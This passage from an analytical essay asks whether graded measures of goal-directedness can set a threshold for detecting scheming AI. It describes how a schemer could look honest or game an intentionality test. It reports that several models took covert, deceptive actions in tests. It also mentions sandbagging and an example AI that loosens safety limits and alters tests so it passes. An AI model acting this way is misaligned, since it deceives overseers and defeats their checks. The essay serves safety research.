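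These two minimums can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. A chess program that searches ahead but never learns has a model of the board and compares alternative moves, so it comes close to deliberating in the sense Adlam and colleagues require. Its rule for turning positions into moves never changes, so it isn't in Class III. The self-adjusting component is in Class III but doesn't compare alternatives.

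*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a minimum that comes from the purpose of explaining behaviour. Its "unity condition" is met when a goal unifies behaviours that no single mechanistic explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sights and smells, and chemistry is unlikely to reveal anything that only these behaviours have in common. In a thermostat, one bending strip explains every closing of the switch, so mentioning a goal adds no unity. This is the most persuasive of the proposals because it identifies what we would lose by giving up talk of goals. But the minimum is low. A house with a thermostat and separate light-operated shutters meets it, because the two mechanisms are unrelated and the goal of warmth unifies what they do.

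### Combining a scale with a minimum

A minimum for counting as goal-directed can be a point on the scale or a separate requirement. If it is a point on the scale, the defender of graded measures has accepted a cut-off. This need not be a problem, because the cut-off can be as rough as the one for "tall", but the ordering alone no longer answers the objection.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* adds a separate requirement to a graded score. It gives a system 0, ½ or 1 on each of nine basic elements of agency and averages the results. It also requires five of these elements to be present at least in part: lasting aims, perception of the situation, a sense of how much things matter, choice within constraints, and revision in the light of results. The thermostat averages 22%, but it fails this requirement because it has no sense of how much things matter.

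A system can meet this minimum with a lower average score than one that falls below it. Among the earlier approaches to building agents that the paper scores, systems that decide when it is worth interrupting their users average 61% but fall below the minimum because they lack choice within constraints. Systems that plan from beliefs, desires and intentions pass with an average of 44%. In another example, an ordinary chatbot fails, but a chat assistant with tools and a lasting memory passes because its score on a single element rises from 0 to ½, which raises its average by less than six percentage points.

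This is consistent, since pregnancy also has stages, and a woman who isn't pregnant is not at a very early one. But it changes which part of the theory answers the triviality objection. The missing element excludes the thermostat and the 22% plays no part, so that element needs the justification. The paper requires an evaluation to draw on something the system keeps beyond its current input and to weigh how much the situation matters. Many ordinary temperature controllers add up past errors and heat more strongly as the total grows. Whether this amounts to weighing how much the cold matters is a question of interpretation, and the low-bar objection arises again for these controllers.

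Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, combine a cut-off with degrees in a way that keeps more of the graded reply. They hold that a system can have agency only if it has the right internal hierarchical structure, and that agency then comes in degrees. But they distinguish agency from goal-directedness, which they trace to influences *outside* the goal-directed system. A thermostat could therefore have a place on the scale of goal-directedness without having any agency. This distinction is stable and accommodates DiFrisco's complaint. However, many people wanted to know about agency, and they could then infer nothing about it from a score for goal-directedness alone.

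The argument about baldness can be used to defend minimums as well as scales. Critics can't reject a requirement to deliberate merely because some systems only half meet it, just as thinning hair doesn't show that nobody is bald. So the absence of a "magic moment" in Dennett's series shows only that any plausible minimum will probably have a blurred edge, which doesn't refute accounts that set one.

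### Realists and reductionists

Goal realists and goal reductionists can use the same scale and mean different things by its scores. Dennett contrasts two similar views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers may guess from the outside. On the other, it is more like having style or talent, where the answer depends partly on what interests us. A realist about goals treats a score for behaviour as evidence of an internal condition, which may be absent when the score is high or present when it is not. For a reductionist, once we know the whole pattern of behaviour, there is nothing further for the score to indicate.

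A realist therefore can't dismiss the thermostat by giving it a low score, because its setpoint is still an internal goal, however simple its behaviour. To show that a network's goal is more interesting than a setpoint, the realist has to describe what else is inside the network, and setting a minimum is a natural way to do so. The graded reply suits reductionists better, because a thermostat's behaviour is a simpler pattern than a mouse's. But reductionists think no hidden fact settles where goals begin, so they must base any cut-off on a purpose, such as judging risk.

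Minimum requirements on internal processes are also awkward for reductionists. A reductionist can accept the difference between the two commuters because they would behave differently with a waterproof bag. But if two systems would behave alike under every possible change, and only one compared outcomes before acting, the reductionist would have to say that both have the same goal.

Dennett holds a position between the two. He thinks the patterns we describe in terms of belief and desire are objective, but that when people deceive themselves there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. A strong realist would insist that there is such a fact, even if the intentional stance can't reveal it. Dennett also warns against confusing the claim that behaviour has such a pattern with the claim that a matching pattern inside the brain produces it. He regards the claim about behaviour as beyond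 doubt, and the claim about the brain as a hypothesis that will probably prove right in some form. For a trained network, even an excellent score for behaviour directly supports only the claim about behaviour.

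## Where a threshold for scheming would have to lie

A cut-off for goal-directedness, like a cut-off for being tall, can depend on what it is used for. If it is used to guard against scheming, a useful cut-off would separate systems that might scheme from systems that can't or won't. A graded measure can provide such a cut-off only if its scores reflect what scheming requires.

### What scheming requires

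*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets three requirements for scheming. The model must have situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is in training, what the training rewards, and roughly how the world works. It must also care about what happens after the current episode, and it must do well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

An episode here is the period whose consequences can affect how training adjusts the model. If training responds only to what happens within ten minutes of an action, the episode lasts ten minutes, even if the developers use the word for a different period. Suppose the model is rewarded for each gold coin it collects in that time. A model that wants coins within ten minutes and a model that wants as many coins as possible over all time may collect the same number in those ten minutes, and so receive the same reward. In that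 case, the reward does not favor the short-term goal over the long-term one.

Carlsmith assumes that the AIs he discusses are goal-directed, in that they use models of the world to make and carry out plans for reaching objectives. But he asks whether scheming needs more goal-directedness than other kinds of good performance. A model that answers short requests well may rely mostly on habits that suit those requests. A schemer's good behaviour has to depend on a calculation about power, and the schemer has to be ready to stop behaving well when a chance comes. His example of a system that falls short is AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. It is plausibly goal-directed to some extent, because it adapts to a range of situations in ways that reliably lead to winning, but it is brittle in other ways. To be a schemer, it would need situational awareness and much more goal-directedness.

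This helps defenders of graded measures, because if scheming requires flexible planning, a minimum score on a scale of flexible planning would exclude many systems that can't scheme. But the published measures were not built to detect Carlsmith's requirements and mostly don't detect them.

| Measure | Awareness of training | Goal beyond the episode | Good behaviour as a means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | No | Only once the system has achieved it | No |
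| Basin of attraction | No | Only if the starting states include chances to seize power | No |
| MEG | No | Only if a later outcome is a target variable | No |
| Agent or device | No | Only if it is a candidate goal | No |
| Use of capabilities | No | No | No |
| Adapting to changed consequences | No | No | Partly |

Kenton and colleagues' test, in the last row, comes closest to the requirement that makes scheming distinctive. If good behaviour no longer led to power, a schemer would have no reason to keep it up, while an honest model would continue. But the experimenter has to convince the model that the consequences have changed, because a schemer that suspects a trick will keep behaving well.

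### High scorers that can't scheme and schemers that look honest

A chess engine that always finds the best move scores the same 196 bits of optimisation power per game as the perfect chess player. It also scores very well on measures based on prediction, since "it wants to win" predicts its moves far better than chance. Any threshold below its score would flag it as a possible schemer, even though it has no concept of being in training and no goals beyond the end of the game.

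That mistake does little harm, because someone can look at the engine and dismiss the alarm. Missing a real schemer is much worse. Suppose two models each make 10,000 two-way choices in training and always choose what their trainers want. One is honest and the other is waiting for an opportunity. For the trainers' goal, each has a MEG of 10,000 × ln 2 ≈ 6,931 nats.

Adding the schemer's real goal to the variables doesn't help. MEG depends only on a system's policy and environment, so two models that behave identically get the same score for every target, including power after training. The theorem on distant goals even implies that a model whose only route to power is good results scores at least as high for good results as for power.

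Now suppose that the 10,000 choices include one real opportunity to betray the trainers, and the schemer takes it. If every choice counts equally, the best prediction gives a probability of 0.9999 to the option the trainers want, and the schemer's score for the trainers' goal falls by 0.15%, to about 6,921 nats. An honest model that makes one careless mistake in 10,000 choices gets the same score.

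A schemer can also score low if, as MacDermott and colleagues warn, the chosen variables leave out what it is really pursuing. For example, a model that schedules deliveries might have a hidden goal of copying itself to other computers. Once in use, it might neglect the deliveries to work on the copying. An observer who measures only punctuality would then see its goal-directedness score fall when it starts to act on its real goal.

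A fainter difference may appear during training. Carlsmith imagines two people with similar abilities applying to work on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who plans to give his wages to animal charities, and Fred loves doing the tasks efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion interferes with his work. If a network's values and skills are mixed together in a similar way, a schemer may do the training tasks slightly worse than a model that cares about them. The schemer would then score lower for the trainers' goal, and a rule that flags high scores would flag the wrong model. Carlsmith doesn't claim that AIs must be like this, and he points out that spies and people who work only for the money often perform well.

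### The cut-off as a decision

None of this shows that a cut-off has to be arbitrary. Let p(s) be the probability that a system with score s is a schemer, L the loss if it schemes and nobody has taken precautions, and C the cost of the precautions. If the precautions would prevent the whole loss, they are worth taking when

p(s) × L > C, or equivalently p(s) > C ÷ L.

If the loss from scheming is 1,000 times the cost of the precautions, the cut-off is the score at which the probability of scheming is 0.1%. Suppose 0.02% of systems scoring 10 are schemers, 0.08% of those scoring 20, and 0.3% of those scoring 30. The cut-off is then a little above 20. If the precautions would prevent only half the loss, they are worth taking only when the probability is above 0.2%, and the cut-off moves up towards 30.

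There can be several cut-offs, because some precautions are more burdensome than others. If the burden of extra monitoring is a hundred-thousandth of the loss, monitoring is worthwhile once the probability reaches 0.001%. If the burden of shelving the model is a hundredth of the loss, the probability must reach 1%. People may disagree about the size of these burdens, but that is an ordinary policy disagreement, unrelated to whether thermostats have goals. The unit of the score doesn't affect which systems are selected, because doubling every score also doubles the cut-off.

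But the calculation needs p(s), the probability of scheming at score s. If this probability is the same at every score, the score is irrelevant. The rule would never require precautions if the probability were 0.05%, and would always require them if it were 0.5%. The probability might also rise and then fall, for instance if the highest scorers are mostly chess engines. The systems that require precautions would then lie in the middle of the scale, and no single cut-off would separate them from the rest.

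Bayes' rule shows how informative a score has to be. Carlsmith's gut estimate is that a model has about a 25% chance of scheming if it is coherently goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better than human, and developers train it with the standard methods of 2023 on varied, long tasks. With a 0.1% threshold for precautions, a low score would have to lower the probability from 25% (odds of 1 to 3) to 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) to make them unnecessary. That score would have to be 333 times as common among non-schemers as among schemers. Someone who starts at 0.01% would need a high score to be about ten times as common among schemers as among non-schemers before taking precautions. But when schemers and honest models behave alike, any score based on their behaviour is equally common in both groups and doesn't change the probability.

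Researchers would have to establish p(s) by scoring systems whose motives they know. The CliffWorld experiments can't help, because an agent on a 40-square grid has no training process to deceive and no power to gain. Researchers could deliberately train some models to scheme and compare their scores with those of ordinary models. Carlsmith suggests such "model organisms" for empirical work. Researchers would still have to interpret the results carefully, because a model trained to scheme may be easier to recognise than one that came to scheme by itself.

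Carlsmith's argument gives a reason to expect that p(s) rises with goal-directedness of the flexible, planning kind. To place a cut-off at 0.1%, we would also need to know how much p(s) rises, and have a scale that measures flexible planning instead of faultless repetition.

### Levels of intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose explicit thresholds in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, though for a different purpose. They worry that AI systems will cause harm through chains of actions that no person chose or foresaw, so that the law can't easily hold anyone responsible. Their Functional Intentionality Test rates a system's behaviour from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (starting actions without a prompt), temporal commitment (sticking to plans) and coherence. The average score determines the system's level.

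| Average score | Level |
|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 to below 2.0 | 1 |
| 2.0 to below 3.0 | 2 |
| 3.0 to below 3.6 | 3 |
| 3.6 or more | 4 |

Their example is an imaginary system that drafts commercial contracts. It revises clauses without direct instructions and keeps its aims through many rounds of drafting, so it scores about 3.0 and reaches level 3. They would then require a lawyer to approve the key clauses, and limit what the system can change by itself and how much it carries over between drafts. More generally, they suggest keeping systems at a level that suits the setting, such as 1 or 2.

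The proposal has an advantage over a bare score because each dimension corresponds to something a developer can change. For example, reducing a system's memory lowers its temporal commitment, and making its planning shallower lowers its foresight. The proposal also reports the five ratings along with the average, which distinguishes systems that a single number would group together. A system rated 4 on everything except a 0 for volition averages 3.2, and a system rated 3 on everything averages 3.0. Both are at level 3, but they probably need different safeguards.

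The levels would work less well as a threshold for scheming. Foresight and temporal commitment overlap with caring about what happens after an episode, but no dimension covers awareness of being in training. The top rating for purpose goes to systems with robust aims that carry over between settings, which describes a trustworthy assistant as well as a schemer. A schemer could also lower its own level. A system that would get 4 on every dimension if it behaved naturally could get 0 for volition by waiting to be told what to do, and 2 for foresight by seeming to notice only the immediate effects of its actions. Its average would then be 2.8, which puts it at level 2.

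Chiappetta and Mahari mention gaming as a risk, but they mean systems that appear *more* intentional in a test than they would be in use. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the test. They call the thresholds provisional, expect them to vary between fields, and leave future studies to link the scores to outcomes such as accountability. They didn't derive the cut-offs at 3.0 and 3.6 by comparing harms and probabilities, so for now the cut-offs are closer to sensible labels than to solutions of the decision problem.

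OpenAI has taken a different approach in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the company added two research categories related to scheming in April 2025: sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could, and undermining safeguards. Both are types of conduct rather than levels of goal-directedness.

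### Testing for deception directly

If the worry is how a model behaves, one could test for deception instead of scoring goal-directedness. OpenAI did this with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They used covert actions as a proxy for scheming, meaning cases where a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. These models are all old now, and the study predates GPT-5.

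They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. To check whether the effect carried over to new situations, they used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built by different methods. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't, deception fell by a much smaller proportion, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI says the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the methods differ.

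These tests measure something much closer to the danger than MEG does, and the results are specific enough for a developer to act on. But the 0.4% is how often a model acted covertly in a set of tests, while the decision rule uses p, the probability that a model is a schemer. A model that cares about nothing beyond the episode might hide a mistake because training rewarded answers that looked finished, and a patient schemer might never act covertly in a test.

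Training against scheming may remove it or teach a model to hide it better, and the two outcomes look the same from outside. OpenAI takes the second possibility seriously. Its researchers could partly check for it because they could read the models' reasoning. Covert actions became more frequent when they removed thoughts about being tested from the reasoning, and less frequent when they added such thoughts. The models also showed more awareness of being tested after the training against scheming, so some of the improvement may have come from that awareness. Ordinary training to improve capabilities also increased this awareness.

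Unlike any goal score, this experiment shows that awareness of a test can *cause* better behaviour, which is one part of what Carlsmith requires of a schemer. It doesn't show that the models behaved better in order to gain power later. The method also depends on being able to read and trust a model's reasoning, and OpenAI considers the field unprepared for models that know when they are being tested and whose reasoning nobody can read.

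### Combining conditions

Another approach is to test for each of Carlsmith's requirements and take precautions only if a system meets them all. Since a schemer must meet every requirement, the probability that a system is a schemer can't exceed the probability that it meets any given requirement. If there is at most a 0.05% chance that a system has situational awareness, there is at most a 0.05% chance that it is a schemer, and a developer whose cut-off is 0.1% needn't measure its goals.

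This correctly rules out the chess engine, which sees only positions on a board, even though every score based on success would flag it. It is much less useful for language models. Carlsmith thinks some work, perhaps including coding, may not need situational awareness, and he recommends avoiding it where possible. But he expects it by default in assistants that answer email, manage appointments and browse the internet, because they need to know a good deal about their own situation to do the job.

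For such models the developer has to rely on tests, and every extra test gives a schemer another chance to escape detection. Suppose there is one test for each of the three requirements, and each test detects 90% of the systems that meet its requirement. If the errors are independent, a rule that requires three positive results catches only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of schemers. If the probability that a model is a schemer starts at 25%, a negative result lowers it to 0.1% only if the whole procedure misses at most about 0.3% of schemers. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, since a model that is good at hiding its goals is likely to be good at hiding its awareness too.

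A score relative to capability, like the one Everitt and colleagues use, has a narrower role. It could help detect sandbagging by revealing a model that does much worse on a safety test than its other results would lead us to expect. But a schemer gets a perfect score if it works as hard as it can in training, or if it holds back equally on every test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives the general reason, which is that a system with misaligned goals could behave well, or fail a safety test, whenever that serves those goals. This is part of its case for also examining a model's internal representations.

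A single cut-off on a single score is the weakest option, although it is the simplest to state and audit. Direct tests give the most relevant evidence about current behaviour, and designing a system to lack something that scheming requires gives the strongest reassurance, where possible. A goal score could still help if it covered many unfamiliar situations, since a system that can't adapt its plans would be bad at scheming. The score would then be one input to an estimate of p, and the cut-off would apply to that estimate.

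### Does capability set the danger?

One might instead conclude that goal-directedness is the wrong thing to measure, because danger depends on capability. A thermostat with the goal of taking over the world would be as harmless as any other thermostat. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that seems to support this. It considers an agent that maximises a fixed consequentialist objective, which scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brings them about. The objective is the designer's imperfect attempt to express what people want.

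They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot that runs on an untrained network falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly generated objective does everything it can to rearrange the world to suit that objective, which is likely to be terrible for people. They call a performance catastrophic if its value to people is below a safety threshold somewhere between these two outcomes.

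Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1 ÷ p_att) × D.

Here p_att is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, where an outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the safety threshold and a value slightly above what the random objective achieves, and it measures how far apart these two probabilities are. If the threshold is 0.5 and the other value is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p_att is also one in a million, the objective must contain at least about 4 million bits.

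Marklund and colleagues expect the real figures to be far larger. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes because any particular one may be out of reach. The theorem assumes that one can't infer the value of one outcome from the value of another. They relax this assumption by allowing known groups of outcomes with equal value, but human preferences may generalise in richer ways, which could reduce the information needed.

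Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from competence. They also prove that for some imperfect objectives, an agent with suitably limited capabilities does better than an uninformed one. These results support using capability as a warning sign, and they show that a system can be catastrophic without scheming. In one of their examples, an AI that must reduce the number of outages on an energy grid loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. It could do this just to score well on its objective, without planning to gain power after training. Even a well-placed threshold for scheming would therefore miss some dangerous systems.

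But the argument doesn't show that goal-directedness is irrelevant, because the agent in the main theorem is already as goal-directed as possible, always choosing a policy that maximises its objective. The theorem therefore compares only perfect maximisers, some more capable than others. It doesn't cover an equally capable system that answers questions without pursuing any outcome.

Even the limit on capability in their second result is close to a limit on goal-directedness. They keep the agent near an uninformed starting policy by choosing policies with probability proportional to

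P₀(π) × exp(λ × expected score of π),

where P₀ is the uninformed starting distribution and λ is what they call optimisation pressure. This has the same form as the formula that MEG uses for a single decision, with λ in place of the rationality parameter β. Lowering λ makes the agent favour high-scoring policies less strongly, and its objective then predicts its choices less well. In this model, "less capable" and "less goal-directed" are partly two names for the same change.

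The question of goals also arises for trained models deployed with frozen parameters. Marklund and colleagues note that such a model isn't explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective, though it might behave as if it were. They leave for future work the question of when frozen systems are safe. Answering it would require a way to tell whether a trained network pursues outcomes, which measures of goal-directedness are supposed to provide.

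In the decision rule, capability mainly affects the loss, and evidence about goals and motives affects the probability. If the worst harm a weak model could do is ten times as great as the burden of the precautions, the precautions are worth taking only when the probability of scheming exceeds 10%. For a model that could do a hundred times more damage, the threshold is 0.1%. The threshold falls as capability grows, and a more capable model may also be more likely to scheme, since it is more likely to understand its situation. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence of harmless motives to do without precautions for a more capable model. A score that is the same for an honest model and a patient schemer can't provide that evidence. A developer with only such a score will have to decide largely from what the model could do.
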